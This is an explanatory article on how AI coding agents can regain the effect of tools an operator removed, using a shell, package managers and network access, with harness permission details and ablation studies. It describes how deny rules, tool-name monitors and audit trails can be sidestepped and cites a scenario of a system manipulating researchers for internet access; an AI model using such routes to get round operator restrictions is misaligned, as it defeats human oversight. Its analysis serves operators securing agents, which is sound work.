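# How AI agents rebuild tools that have been taken away, using a shell, package managers and the network

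## What does removing a tool take away from an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. A tool is a named function, such as one that reads a file or fetches a web page. A program called the harness offers the model these tools, runs its calls and enforces rules on them. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness around its model, Claude.

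Tool removal means withholding or withdrawing a named tool while the agent keeps others. For example, someone who wants a coding agent to stay off the web while it works on a private codebase may switch off only its web fetcher. This can take as little as one line in a settings file. But a coding agent usually keeps a shell, a command line through which it can run programs, including ones it has just written. It often keeps an installer and a network connection as well. The agent may be able to use these to regain the removed tool's effect, which is called reconstruction. The substitute is the script, installed library or direct web call that does the removed tool's work.

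### How a call reaches the machine

A language model only produces text. Before it can use a tool, the harness must send it a definition, which in the format of Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* contains a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. To use the tool, the model writes a request with the inputs filled in. The harness reads the request and decides whether to carry it out. If it does, it runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model never acts on the machine directly, which is why the controls between request and action matter, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026).

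The model also retains nothing between requests. Claude Code re-sends the system prompt, the tool definitions, and every earlier message and result each time, as Anthropic explains in its notes on caching. So for the model, a tool is a passage of text in the request plus a harness that will run the matching call, and an operator can remove either one.

The checks on a call come in a fixed order. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on top of Claude Code, a call goes first to hooks, which are scripts the operator supplies, then to the deny rules, then to the rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode and the allow rules, and last to a function in the operator's own application. Anthropic gives deny rules real force in this order. A matching one stops the call even if a hook has approved it, and even in the mode that skips permission prompts. (An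 extension that the user installs, which Anthropic calls a mod, can override a deny rule where no organisation manages the settings.)

Each of these checks applies to a call to a named tool. The shell is also a named tool, but it is hard to restrict because its input is a program. A shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including installing packages and making network requests, according to *Allowing and denying tool use*, part of GitHub's documentation for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI.

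A package manager, such as pip or npm, is a program that a shell can start. It downloads and installs software libraries that other people have written, so the agent has less to write itself. Network access lets programs exchange data with other machines. An agent may have some of these three without the others. A shell without a network can still process whatever is on the machine, but a package manager needs access to its registry or a local copy of it. An agent with networked tools but no shell can make only the kinds of request that those tools support.

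Claude Code's defaults show how far a shell overlaps with dedicated tools. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves out two search tools, Glob and Grep, and the model searches with ordinary command-line programs instead. Anthropic made this choice because it judged the shell sufficient for searching, not to restrict the model.

### Four arrangements that go by the name of removal

In the simplest arrangement, the operator starts the session with a list of tools, and the harness gives the model definitions for only those tools. Claude Code and Copilot CLI both have a startup option for this.

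An operator can also withdraw a tool. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code that consists of a tool's bare name, such as `WebFetch`, removes the tool from the model's context. If the rule is there from the start, the result is the same as never offering the tool. If the operator adds it halfway through a session, the model cannot use the tool from its next call on, but it may still have the tool's definition, which describes what the tool did. Without tool search, a feature that loads some tool definitions only on demand, Claude Code deletes the definition from the next request. With tool search, which is on by default for supported models, Claude Code keeps the definition and refuses the calls, because deleting the definition would change the opening of every later request and force the system to reprocess the whole conversation.

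A scoped deny rule such as `Bash(rm *)` blocks by pattern. It leaves the shell tool (Bash, in Claude Code) available and refuses the calls that match, here commands that start with the file-deletion program. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad denial. Claude Code also splits compound commands into their parts and finds a denied command inside a loop or a nested expression. But it is still matching text, so a rule can miss the same program written in a different form. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

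Rules on file paths have a similar limit. A rule that denies edits in a directory applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to the common shell commands that it recognises as operating on files, but not to a script that opens the files itself.

Lastly, the operator can tell the model not to use the tool, in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Anthropic says such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The tool is still available, so the restriction works only if the model complies.

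The harness will not run a tool that is never offered or is denied by its bare name. A deny pattern blocks only the calls it matches, and an instruction blocks none. As long as the agent has a shell, though, none of these four arrangements guarantees that it can't produce the tool's effect another way.

An example in GitHub's documentation shows that removing web tools does little to block network access when the agent still has a shell. Copilot CLI separates the tools the model knows about from the permission to call them, and GitHub's stated reason for hiding a tool is that the model may waste attempts on a forbidden tool it can see. One sample configuration offers the model a shell and a few tools for viewing, editing and searching files, approves git commands other than pushes in advance, and leaves out the web tools. GitHub describes the resulting session as unable to reach the internet,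 but the same page lists network requests among the things a shell command can do. The agent needs a person's approval to run commands outside the pre-approved set, and that requirement, more than the missing web tools, keeps it from general web access.

### What a tool consists of

A tool can be divided into a procedure, the data or service it reaches, the credential it acts with, and the checks and log around it. This division isn't vendor terminology, but it is useful for analysis because code can replace only some of the parts.

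A tool's procedure is the sequence of steps it carries out. Claude Code's Edit tool, for instance, finds an exact string in a file and replaces it with another. A model that can write programs can reproduce this procedure and most other tool procedures, though the copy may be worse than the original.

Data and services are different because code can only reach them if a path exists. Local files usually have one. The University of Vermont points out that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the shell and any program the shell starts, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Web search is harder to replace. Claude Code's search tool sends queries to Anthropic's search service, and a script cannot create an index of the web, so the agent would have to find another search service and be able to connect to it.

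A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that the caller may act. Suppose an agent has a tool that posts to a company's Slack workspace, and the tool's server holds the key. The agent can't create a second key by writing code, but it can use one stored somewhere it has access to. The Vermont guide warns that, without file restrictions, Claude Code can get at authentication keys stored on the computer. Removing the Slack tool therefore takes away the agent's ability to post only if the shell can't read a copy of the key somewhere else.

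Removing a tool can deprive the operator of its checks and of a clear record of what the agent did. The Edit tool replaces a string only if it occurs exactly once in the file or the model has asked to change every occurrence. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of a file before each edit so that the user can rewind. Rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used the file editing tools on that file in the same conversation. When the model searches through the shell, the operator's hooks and permission rules receive a Bash call without the search tool's name. Likewise, a monitor that counted web fetches by tool name would count none after the fetch tool was removed, however many pages the agent went on to download. An agent could write its own checks into a substitute, but nothing would force it to follow them.

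If this is right, removing a tool limits an agent most when the tool's value comes from a credential or a private service, and least when the tool is mostly a procedure.

### When removal prevents an effect

The idea can be put as a test. The formulation is original analysis and not a published result.

Let *s*₀ be the situation in which the agent starts: the files, the installed software, the hosts it can contact, the keys it can read. Let *A* be the set of actions open to it once tool *t* is gone, where an action is one concrete call to one remaining tool, such as running one particular program in the shell. Let *E* be the effect that the operator wants to rule out, described as the set of situations in which it has happened. And let *R*(*s*₀, *A*) be every situation that some finite sequence of actions from *A* can bring about, starting from *s*₀. Then:

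removing *t* prevents *E* if and only if *R*(*s*₀, *A*) ∩ *E* = ∅

Removing a tool prevents an effect only if no combination of the remaining actions produces it. The set *A* can grow as the agent works, because writing a script or installing a library makes new actions possible. An action therefore needs to be available only when the agent takes it.

Whether removing a tool prevents *E* depends on how the operator describes *E*. If *E* is "the harness runs WebFetch", removing WebFetch prevents it by definition, so the operator learns nothing. If *E* is "text from an outside website reaches the agent", the operator does not yet know whether the removal prevents it.

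A single working sequence of actions is enough to show that removing a tool has failed. Showing that it has succeeded is harder, because that means ruling out every possible sequence, and no number of failed attempts does that. The practical solution is to find a point that all sequences must pass through, such as the operating system's control over network connections, and block them there.

*A* is not always the old set of actions minus *t*, because a harness may add or remove other tools when an operator removes one. If an operator denies Claude Code the Bash tool on macOS or Linux, the two search tools that Anthropic leaves out by default come back. On Windows machines with Git Bash, a Bash shell for that system, any rule that denies Bash, even for one kind of command, also turns off the separate tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Anthropic's reason is that Claude could otherwise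 run in PowerShell what the rule denies in Bash. Anthropic applied the test here by looking at what the remaining tools could do and turning off the duplicate, though an operator can choose to keep PowerShell on.

The nearest published idea comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that has not been peer reviewed. It distinguishes three sets of behaviours. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical resources. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the resources and opportunities at hand, which the paper calls its available affordances. Reachable capabilities are these plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it could make available from its present position. The paper gives the example of GPT-4,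 which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could, with web access, navigate to a calculator and add them there.

In Sharkey and colleagues' vocabulary, removing a tool narrows an agent's contextual capabilities and leaves its absolute ones unchanged. The removal achieves what the operator hopes only if the effect is no longer among the reachable capabilities either. These terms fit the test closely but not perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues describe everything a system can do, so that auditors can decide how much scrutiny it needs, while the test concerns one effect after one change. It is also hard to separate contextual from reachable capabilities when an agent has a shell. Fetching a page by script could count as either, though the calculator example suggests it is reachable. The test is unaffected because *R* includes both.

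Two of their observations also apply here. First, they imagine a system whose only outlet is a terminal to its researchers, and which manipulates them into giving it internet access. Permission prompts are a far milder case. If a person may approve an action, that action belongs in *A*. Second, they separate a system's propensities, its tendencies to do one thing over another, from its capabilities. The test shows whether a route exists, but an agent may fail to find it, or may report that it has no web tool and stop. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

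### A removed web fetcher in four settings

An operator might deny WebFetch by bare name to keep the text of outside web pages from reaching the agent.

WebFetch takes an address and a question. It downloads the page, converts it to Markdown, and usually passes it to a separate model call that answers the question, so the agent receives the answer instead of the page. This procedure relies on the public web, and public pages need no credential. Much of the rest of the tool consists of checks. Depending on the permission mode, a person has to approve any domain that no rule covers and that Anthropic has not approved in advance. The domain must also pass a safety check before the fetch. WebFetch refuses addresses on the local machine, and when a page redirects to a different host, it reports the new address and the agent has to make a new call.

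If the agent has a **shell with an open network**, removing WebFetch does not stop it from reading web pages. It can download a page with a standard program or a few lines of code, which Anthropic's documentation recommends for getting unprocessed pages. This may give the agent more of the page than WebFetch did, because WebFetch's extraction step drops material by design. The shell can also reach servers on the local machine, which WebFetch does not access. Removing WebFetch does remove its domain prompt and safety check. The shell also asks for approval in some modes, but the person then has to judge a command instead of a domain. At worst, an operator who wanted to reduce web access ends up with the same access and fewer checks on it.

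**Shell with an allowlist.** A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system or a separate machine enforces on a running program, lets the shell's programs contact only listed hosts. The agent can still reach pages on those hosts. It can reach other pages only if a listed host passes their content along or if the user or a classifier approves an exception. Claude Code can ask the user about an unlisted host or, in its automatic mode, have the classifier decide, which is a model that reviews actions in the user's place. Removing WebFetch does reduce access here, because WebFetch can read a set of documentation sites without asking and sandboxed commands do not inherit that permission.

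The wording of a deny rule also affects whether it restricts the shell. Denying `WebFetch` and denying `WebFetch(domain:*)` both block the tool for every address, but only the second adds the domain to the sandbox's list of denied domains, which applies to the shell. The bare `WebFetch` rule removes the tool and leaves the shell's allowlist unchanged.

An agent with a shell but no network can still write the procedure, but can run it only on material already on the machine, such as documentation that came with an installed library. The shell can't reach a live page, but the agent may still be able to, because Claude Code's sandbox governs shell commands and the programs they start, while other tools have their own connections. The search tool would still work, though it returns page titles and addresses without the text. The test covers all the remaining actions, so an operator has to check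 the other tools before concluding that the effect is prevented.

An agent with file tools but no shell can write a script to fetch pages but can't run it. Whether it can still fetch pages then depends on which networked tools are left. Some may come through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets outside programs give an agent extra tools. A browser tool supplied this way would fully restore the agent's ability to fetch pages. Cowork, a type of session in Anthropic's Claude desktop app, has its own shell and fetch tools under other names, and a rule that denies all of Bash or WebFetch applies to them too. Such a rule doesn't cover a third party's fetch tool, so the operator has to deny that tool by name or deny all MCP tools with a wildcard.

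## How do agents rebuild a missing tool with their own code?

When a removed tool was mostly a procedure, an agent with a shell can often write a program that carries out the same steps. The agent finds out what is already on the computer and builds the missing piece from it, much as a programmer would on an unfamiliar machine.

### Counting spreadsheet rows without a spreadsheet tool

Suppose an operator has removed an agent's spreadsheet reader, and a user then asks how many orders are in `orders.xlsx`. The agent still has a shell on a machine with the programming language Python, but no spreadsheet library or network connection. The case is invented, but the details of the file format are real.

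The agent first has to stop calling the missing spreadsheet reader and look for another way to read the file. Some models fail at this step. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the file, search and web tools away from four models and left them a shell. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling the kinds of tools it had learned to use in training, although the harness no longer offered them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The harness can also cause this problem. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), when recovery hints recommend a tool the agent lacks, the agent attempts impossible actions and gets stuck in error loops.

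An agent that turns to the shell can next check what the machine has. It can list the available programs and try to load a spreadsheet library in Python, which fails here. (With a network connection, it might simply install one.)

The agent then looks for simpler functions that the missing one relies on. An `.xlsx` file is a zip archive of several files, most of them in XML, a text format that labels data with named tags. Python's standard library, which comes with the language, can open zip archives and parse XML, so the agent has everything it needs to count rows. If the model did not learn the format's layout in training, the agent can list the archive's contents and read them.

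The script is short. It opens the archive, reads the file that lists the workbook's sheets, follows the reference to the right sheet and counts the row tags there. A full spreadsheet library also has to handle dates, formulas, formatting and text, which is usually stored in a separate shared list. The agent can ignore all of that because it only needs to count rows.

The first run may well print zero. The tags in these files belong to a namespace, and Python's XML parser adds the namespace's full name to each tag, so a search for plain `row` finds nothing. Zero is obviously wrong for a file full of orders, so the agent can print a few tags, find the longer names and correct the search.

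If the script now prints 1,204, the count may still be wrong, because it could include a header row and rows that contain only formatting, such as a coloured background. With one header and three blank coloured rows, the file has 1,200 orders. This mistake is harder to catch than the first because 1,204 looks plausible, but printing the first and last few rows would reveal it.

Finally, the agent can save a version of the script that accepts any file name. It can then answer the next question about a workbook with one command instead of repeating the whole process, as long as the saved file still exists.

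An agent may skip some of these steps or run several in one command. *ToolSmith* (2026), a system that generates tools for agents that search with both text and images, separates them into a fixed pipeline. It first runs an agent with eight basic tools on training questions and collects the wrong answers. If a model reviews a failure and finds that the agent needed a new tool, the system records the question, the tools the agent had tried and the reason it failed. It then either reuses an existing tool or has a model write one in Python. A new tool must pass verification before it enters the catalogue, from which the system retrieves tools for later questions. An agent that improvises a script during a task has no verification stage unless the model or the harness adds one.

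### How much the shell already covers

Often the agent doesn't need to write a script, because the shell's ordinary programs can already do what the missing tool did. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and counted the tools each gives its model. Aider has the fewest, with none. In Aider, the user picks the files, and the harness applies the edits that the model writes as text. Moatless Tools has the most, with 37, of which a typical session uses about 15.

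Agents differ much more in how many tools they have than in what those tools do. Rombaut found the same four functions in every agent whose model chooses its own actions: reading files, searching them, editing them and executing programs. Agents with many tools often split one function among several of them. Moatless Tools has six search tools, whereas OpenHands has none and searches through its shell. The only tool in mini-swe-agent is a shell, which it uses for all four functions.

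This makes it likely that an agent with a shell can regain any of the four functions after losing the dedicated tool. The evidence is indirect, though, because Rombaut classified code and didn't test how well the shell does each job. None of these agents had lost a tool, either. mini-swe-agent was designed around a shell from the start, whereas an agent denied a tool may have been prompted or trained to expect it. All four functions also involve files and programs that the agent can already reach, so the taxonomy is of little use for predicting whether an agent can rebuild tools that depend on a remote service or a credential.

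Records of what agents do are consistent with this. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied bug-fixing agents on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests to check each fix. For three of the agents, they compared how often the model used each kind of tool.

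MASAI has many specialised tools, including one for listing a directory, which other agents do with a shell command. It uses its shell almost exclusively to run Python files. OpenHands has fewer specialised tools and uses its shell more, whichever of two language models it runs on. All three agents use the shell most often to run Python files, then mainly to change directories, list their contents and search.

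Agents seem to use the shell for whatever their dedicated tools don't do. But MASAI and OpenHands also differ in their prompts and in how they divide up the work, and any of these differences could affect how much they use the shell. The MASAI traces come from only one model, GPT-4o. Comparing finished agents also can't show what either would do if an operator took away one of its tools.

### Agents that write tools as they work

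Models wrote their own tools well before current coding agents existed. Voyager (2023) built a library of small programs for playing Minecraft, CREATOR (2023) had a model write a tool before using it to solve a problem, and CodeAct (2024) replaced structured tool calls with Python code.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to software repair. Its agent is a modified mini-swe-agent, so it starts each task with only a shell. The opening prompt includes instructions for creating a tool, which is a script the agent can run. After every step, the model receives a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

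With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote about three tools per task. Many were for editing, viewing or searching files, and other coding agents get such tools ready-made. One editing script prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard command-line editor `sed` reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, so an agent may carry on as if the edit had worked. A search script shows the lines around each match, and it keeps the output short enough for the model to use by skipping irrelevant folders and stopping after 20 results.

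The closest parallel to the spreadsheet case is a script for reading MARC files, a format for library catalogue records. The agent was working on Open Library, a cataloguing project whose test cases included binary MARC files that simple shell commands can't easily display. Its script loaded a MARC parser from the project's own code and printed the records in readable form. An agent can therefore build a substitute tool from lower-level functions in the project it is working on, as well as from a standard library. Xia and colleagues point out that the need for this script was not obvious at the start of the task. For the same reason, an operator will have difficulty listing in advance everything an agent might build.

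Xia and colleagues also measured whether it helped the agent to write its own tools. On 50 tasks, the plain shell agent solved 62%. It solved 64% with the instructions on tool-writing, and 76% with the reminder after each step as well. Each task is worth two percentage points, so these figures are rough. On all 500 tasks the gain was smaller, from 70.6% to 75.4%.

The benefit of making tools depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 improved from 60% to 68% on the 50 tasks, but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14%. Xia and colleagues read its runs and found that it failed to understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

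The prompt kept suggesting new tools, so these results show that capable models can build them when asked, but not how often a model would do so unprompted after losing one. The plain agent solved 62% of the tasks with ordinary commands, though it often needed several steps for a basic job such as a search. An agent can therefore regain a function without saving a file that an operator would recognise as a tool.

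### Experiments that take tools away

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure what changes. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI in three versions. The first had its normal tools. The second lost its file-editing tools but kept a shell and the tools for reading and searching. The third had only one tool, which ran Python and shell code. Each version attempted 100 bug-fixing tasks and 93 computing tasks three times.

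Pass rates stayed within three percentage points of each other. On the bug-fixing tasks, Claude Code with the single tool scored 1.7 points lower than with its normal tools, and Codex CLI scored 0.3 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The agents reached these similar scores in different ways. Without Edit, Claude Code had to write a script for every change to a file, and its model produced 40% more output on the bug-fixing tasks. The extra output tended to grow with the amount of editing. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate ordinary shell programs, but Edit's exact replacement is awkward to express in a shell. Codex CLI instead combined several operations in one script and made 17.1 tool calls per run, down from 22.9.

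The Claude Code half of this experiment tests actual tool removal, because the harness disallowed the tools. Codex CLI had no setting to turn off its structured editing tool, so the researchers told the model in the prompt not to use it. The model mostly complied. In one set of runs, it used the tool 344 times with the normal tools, 7 times in the shell version and 4 times in the single-tool version. In both agents, the lost function was editing local files, which a shell can do without any outside service.

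Other models may fare differently. In the ablation by Fan and colleagues, the largest Nemotron model solved slightly more bug-fixing tasks with only a shell than with the full set of tools (69.4% against 65.8%). It also made 32% fewer calls, which the researchers take as a sign that it did more with each command. Mistral Medium 3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, and about a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit to any file. So a model that performs well with dedicated tools may not perform well without them. The researchers removed seven tools at once, along with the checks and automatic error reports attached to the file tools, so the scores don't show which removal mattered.

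In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed programs from the machine that the agent worked on, whereas the earlier experiments removed tools that the harness offers by name. They gave agents 100 already fixed faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to reproduce each one in a virtual machine. The agents often relied on specialised command-line utilities for configuring parts of the kernel. For the ablation, the researchers deleted these utilities from the virtual machine, told the agents not to use them and blocked any attempt to run them, but changed nothing else.

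They did this at two reasoning settings, which also used different models: GPT-5.1 Codex at medium reasoning and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at extra-high reasoning.

| | Medium | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the utilities | 47% | 56% |
| Success without them | 50% | 46% |
| Change in source-browsing calls per case | +14.3 | +5.2 |
| Change in interactions with the virtual machine per case | −10.5 | −20.7 |
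| Successful programs that used command-line utilities, before removal | 27 of 47 | 31 of 56 |
| The same, after removal | 1 of 50 | 2 of 46 |

Neither change in success was statistically significant (*p* = 0.78 at the medium setting and 0.20 at the extra-high one), but the utilities may still have made a difference. A rough calculation from the published counts, which treats the two sets of runs as independent, gives a 95% interval for the change at the extra-high setting of a 24-point fall to a 4-point rise. Scores also vary by chance. When Pu and colleagues repeated the extra-high runs with the utilities in place, success dropped from 56% to 52%.

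The change in behaviour is much clearer. More than half of the successful programs used command-line utilities before the removal, and almost none did afterwards. As in the spreadsheet example, the agents moved to lower-level functions, writing programs that called the operating system and its libraries directly. They also read more of the kernel's source code and interacted less with the virtual machine.

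Pu and colleagues traced one case in detail. When the utilities were available, the agent made a mistake in its own program and switched to a utility that did the step for it. Without them, it read the relevant source code, found the mistake and corrected its program. At least in this case, the utility had let the agent skip a problem it could solve.

The agents could browse the full kernel source, and they could compile and run programs as often as they liked within a ten-hour limit. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an ablation result holds only for the configuration in which the researchers removed the component. Since the agents made up for the missing utilities partly by reading more source code, an agent without access to the source might have done worse. Pu and colleagues checked the logs and found that the agents obeyed the ban on the utilities. The agents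 were allowed to write their own programs, so the experiment shows reconstruction by a permitted route and doesn't test whether an agent would rebuild a tool against instructions.

In the same study, the agents did not rebuild the debugger, a tool for pausing the running kernel and inspecting its memory. Pu and colleagues removed it and told the agents not to install or use another one. Success stayed the same at the medium setting and fell by one point at the extra-high setting. The agents occasionally tried to open the kernel's built-in tracing files, but the virtual machine had those features disabled. The researchers found no sign of a substitute that gave a comparable view of the kernel.

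The agents may have built no substitute because they were following the instruction, or because they had little need for a debugger, which they had mainly used to confirm what they already suspected. A debugger for a running kernel is also much harder to write than a row counter. The logs don't show which of these reasons applied, so the absence of a substitute is weak evidence that the agents couldn't build one.

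## What does a package manager add?

An agent can write a row counter in a few minutes, but with a package manager it can also use software that took other people years to write. The packages come from a registry, a server that stores them under unique names. The main public registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm.

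### Functions that are too hard to write on the spot

Suppose an operator has removed an agent's transcription tool, and a user asks it to transcribe a recorded interview. The agent can write code to open the audio file, but accurate speech recognition depends on a model trained on a large collection of recorded speech, and the agent has neither the recordings nor the time to train one. If it can install a speech recognition library and download a trained model, it only has to write a short script.

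Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, also works best with a trained model. Reading web pages often requires browser automation, because many pages build their content by running JavaScript and a program needs a full browser to get the text that a person would see. Writing a browser for one task is impractical, but a library such as Playwright can control an existing one.

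A package can supply a difficult procedure and, if it includes trained weights, data that the agent could not have produced. It can't supply a credential or access to a private service.

Being able to install packages also changes which tools are worth rebuilding. When an agent has to write everything itself, harder functions take more effort to replace. When it can install software, the effort depends mostly on how easily the software installs, so speech recognition may take less effort than an obscure file format that no library supports. Access to the package registry may not be enough, though, because Playwright downloads its browsers separately and many speech libraries download their model weights from another server.

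### Systems that turn published software into tools

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, which turns the code that scientists publish with their papers into tools for agents. A user provides a one-sentence task description, the address of a code repository and a list of inputs with example values. An agent installs the repository in a clean container, an isolated environment for running software, and downloads the libraries, models and datasets the code needs. ToolMaker saves this environment as a snapshot. A model then reads the code, plans and writes a Python function, and ToolMaker runs the function on the example. If the model judges that the run failed or the output is implausible, it looks for the cause and rewrites the function, and ToolMaker tries again from the snapshot.

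ToolMaker attempted 15 tasks, most of them medical, and a tool counted as correct only if it passed all of its hidden tests. ToolMaker produced 12 correct tools. OpenHands, running on the same model, produced three, and its installation script crashed in seven cases. ToolMaker averaged 21.8 actions and $0.94 per tool, against 7.5 actions and $0.15 for OpenHands, so some of its advantage may come from trying for longer. Its most expensive correct tool, which trains a classifier on pathology slides, took nine rounds of correction and cost $2.27.

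Wölflein and colleagues only included repositories that they had managed to install themselves, so ToolMaker would probably do worse on a random repository. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach in *Code2MCP* and converted 32 of 50 scientific and engineering repositories. A conversion counted as a success only if at least three of the documented functions worked. More than half of the recorded failures came from rebuilding the software's environment or working out how to call its code. Both systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

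Alita (2025) is a general assistant that starts with a few basic tools, including a web browser, and makes others as it needs them. It searches for relevant open-source software, writes a script that uses it, and installs the script's dependencies in a separate environment. It can save working scripts as MCP servers for reuse. *Phronix* (2026) notes that Alita answered 75.15% of questions correctly on the first attempt in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its higher published score of 87.27% allows three attempts per question, as *Autogenesis* (2026) points out. *Autogenesis* also warns that the systems on GAIA use different models, tools and budgets. The scores therefore show that a system with few starting tools can do well, but not how much making new tools contributed.

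Later systems put more emphasis on keeping what they build. *Phronix* saves repeatable steps as executable tools, stores guidance for matters of judgement separately, and makes both available to later tasks. The agent in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with no tools and made 97 while working through the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Its most used tools across five benchmarks included web search, page fetching and a calculator. An operator who removes web tools therefore removes functions that this agent built for itself and relied on heavily.

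Li and colleagues also compared saved tools with newly written code. On 200 questions, their agent scored between 47.5% and 51.5%, depending on how many questions it handled at once. The same model with only a Python interpreter scored 40%. About 82% of the interpreter's runs succeeded, compared with over 99% of calls to saved tools. The researchers think the failed runs cluttered the model's context and harmed its reasoning. Code that has already worked is less likely to fail, which is also a reason to install an established library.

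The saved tools were useful beyond the questions that prompted them. When Li and colleagues gave the agent the tools it had saved from Humanity's Last Exam, it needed no new ones on two of the other benchmarks. If an operator's agents share storage between sessions, a substitute that one agent builds could also serve all later agents.

### What coding agents install in practice

ToolMaker and Alita are designed to make tools, so we can learn little from them about how often an ordinary coding agent installs packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. The agent's code imported a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, a package that the project needs to run. The most common addition to Python projects was `requests`, a library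 for fetching data over the web. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add few packages because they often have trouble installing them.

The 1.3% figure may be too low. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, but the percentages in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) imply about 24,000 additions by agents in a somewhat larger part of the same collection. That study covered seven package ecosystems instead of four programming languages, but that hardly explains an elevenfold difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which draws on the same collection, lists dependency management among the tasks that agents support most often.

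Pull requests also don't show the installs that matter most for rebuilding tools. An agent that installs a speech library to transcribe one file has no reason to add it to the project, so the install never appears in a pull request. An operator would have to look for it in shell logs or registry traffic.

It is also unclear when an agent installs a library and when it writes its own code. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes an experiment on this question but has no results yet. When models do choose a library, earlier work cited in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that they favoured popular ones over equally good but less known ones. Twist and Zhang found more variety, with 3,988 different external libraries in their sample, perhaps because an agent can see what a project already uses.

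### Installing means connecting and running code

An installer gives the agent a network connection, which an operator may overlook. It downloads files from outside and sends requests that reveal at least which packages the agent wants. Restricting it to a public registry may limit what it can download less than an operator expects, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and according to Churilov neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Some package managers also accept packages from addresses outside the registry, so an operator who approves the installer may be approving more destinations than intended.

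Installing a package can also run code that its author wrote. An npm package can include scripts for the package manager to run during installation, and a Python package that arrives as source code may run its own build program. Even if these scripts are turned off, the package's code runs when the agent's program loads it. That code normally has the same access as the agent's shell, including any credentials the shell can read. Most packages depend on others, which the package manager installs too, so one command can bring in code from dozens of authors. A person who approves the command usually sees only the name of the package the agent requested.

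Even a legitimate package may have a known security flaw. Singla and colleagues checked the versions that agents and people added or updated against the flaws that were public at the time. Agents chose a vulnerable version 2.46% of the time, and people 1.64%. For about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a corrected version already existed, so many of those choices were avoidable. The agents and people may have been working on different tasks, so the difference in rates doesn't show that agents choose worse in the same situation.

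### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Installing one usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the install succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study had asked 2024 models the same questions and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models.

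All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Registration is still uncommon, with 25 of 2,282 invented names registered within about six months. At least one of those 25 carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

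Models that people run on their own computers may make more mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checking program flagged 179 of the 823 package names that such models produced. Half of the flagged names, or about 11% of the total, did not exist. The rest existed but had suspicious-looking details, which does not prove that they were malicious. Some confusion arises because a library's name in code can differ from its package name. For example, Python code loads scikit-image as `skimage`, and the checker flagged a separate package called `skimage`.

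Churilov tested single answers, so the risk for agents could be higher or lower. An agent can look up a name before installing it, and it will get an error if nobody has registered that name. But if the agent installs packages without asking, no person has a chance to notice an odd name before the code runs.

### Four installation policies

An operator can forbid installs, preinstall a fixed set of packages, provide a reviewed internal mirror or allow open access.

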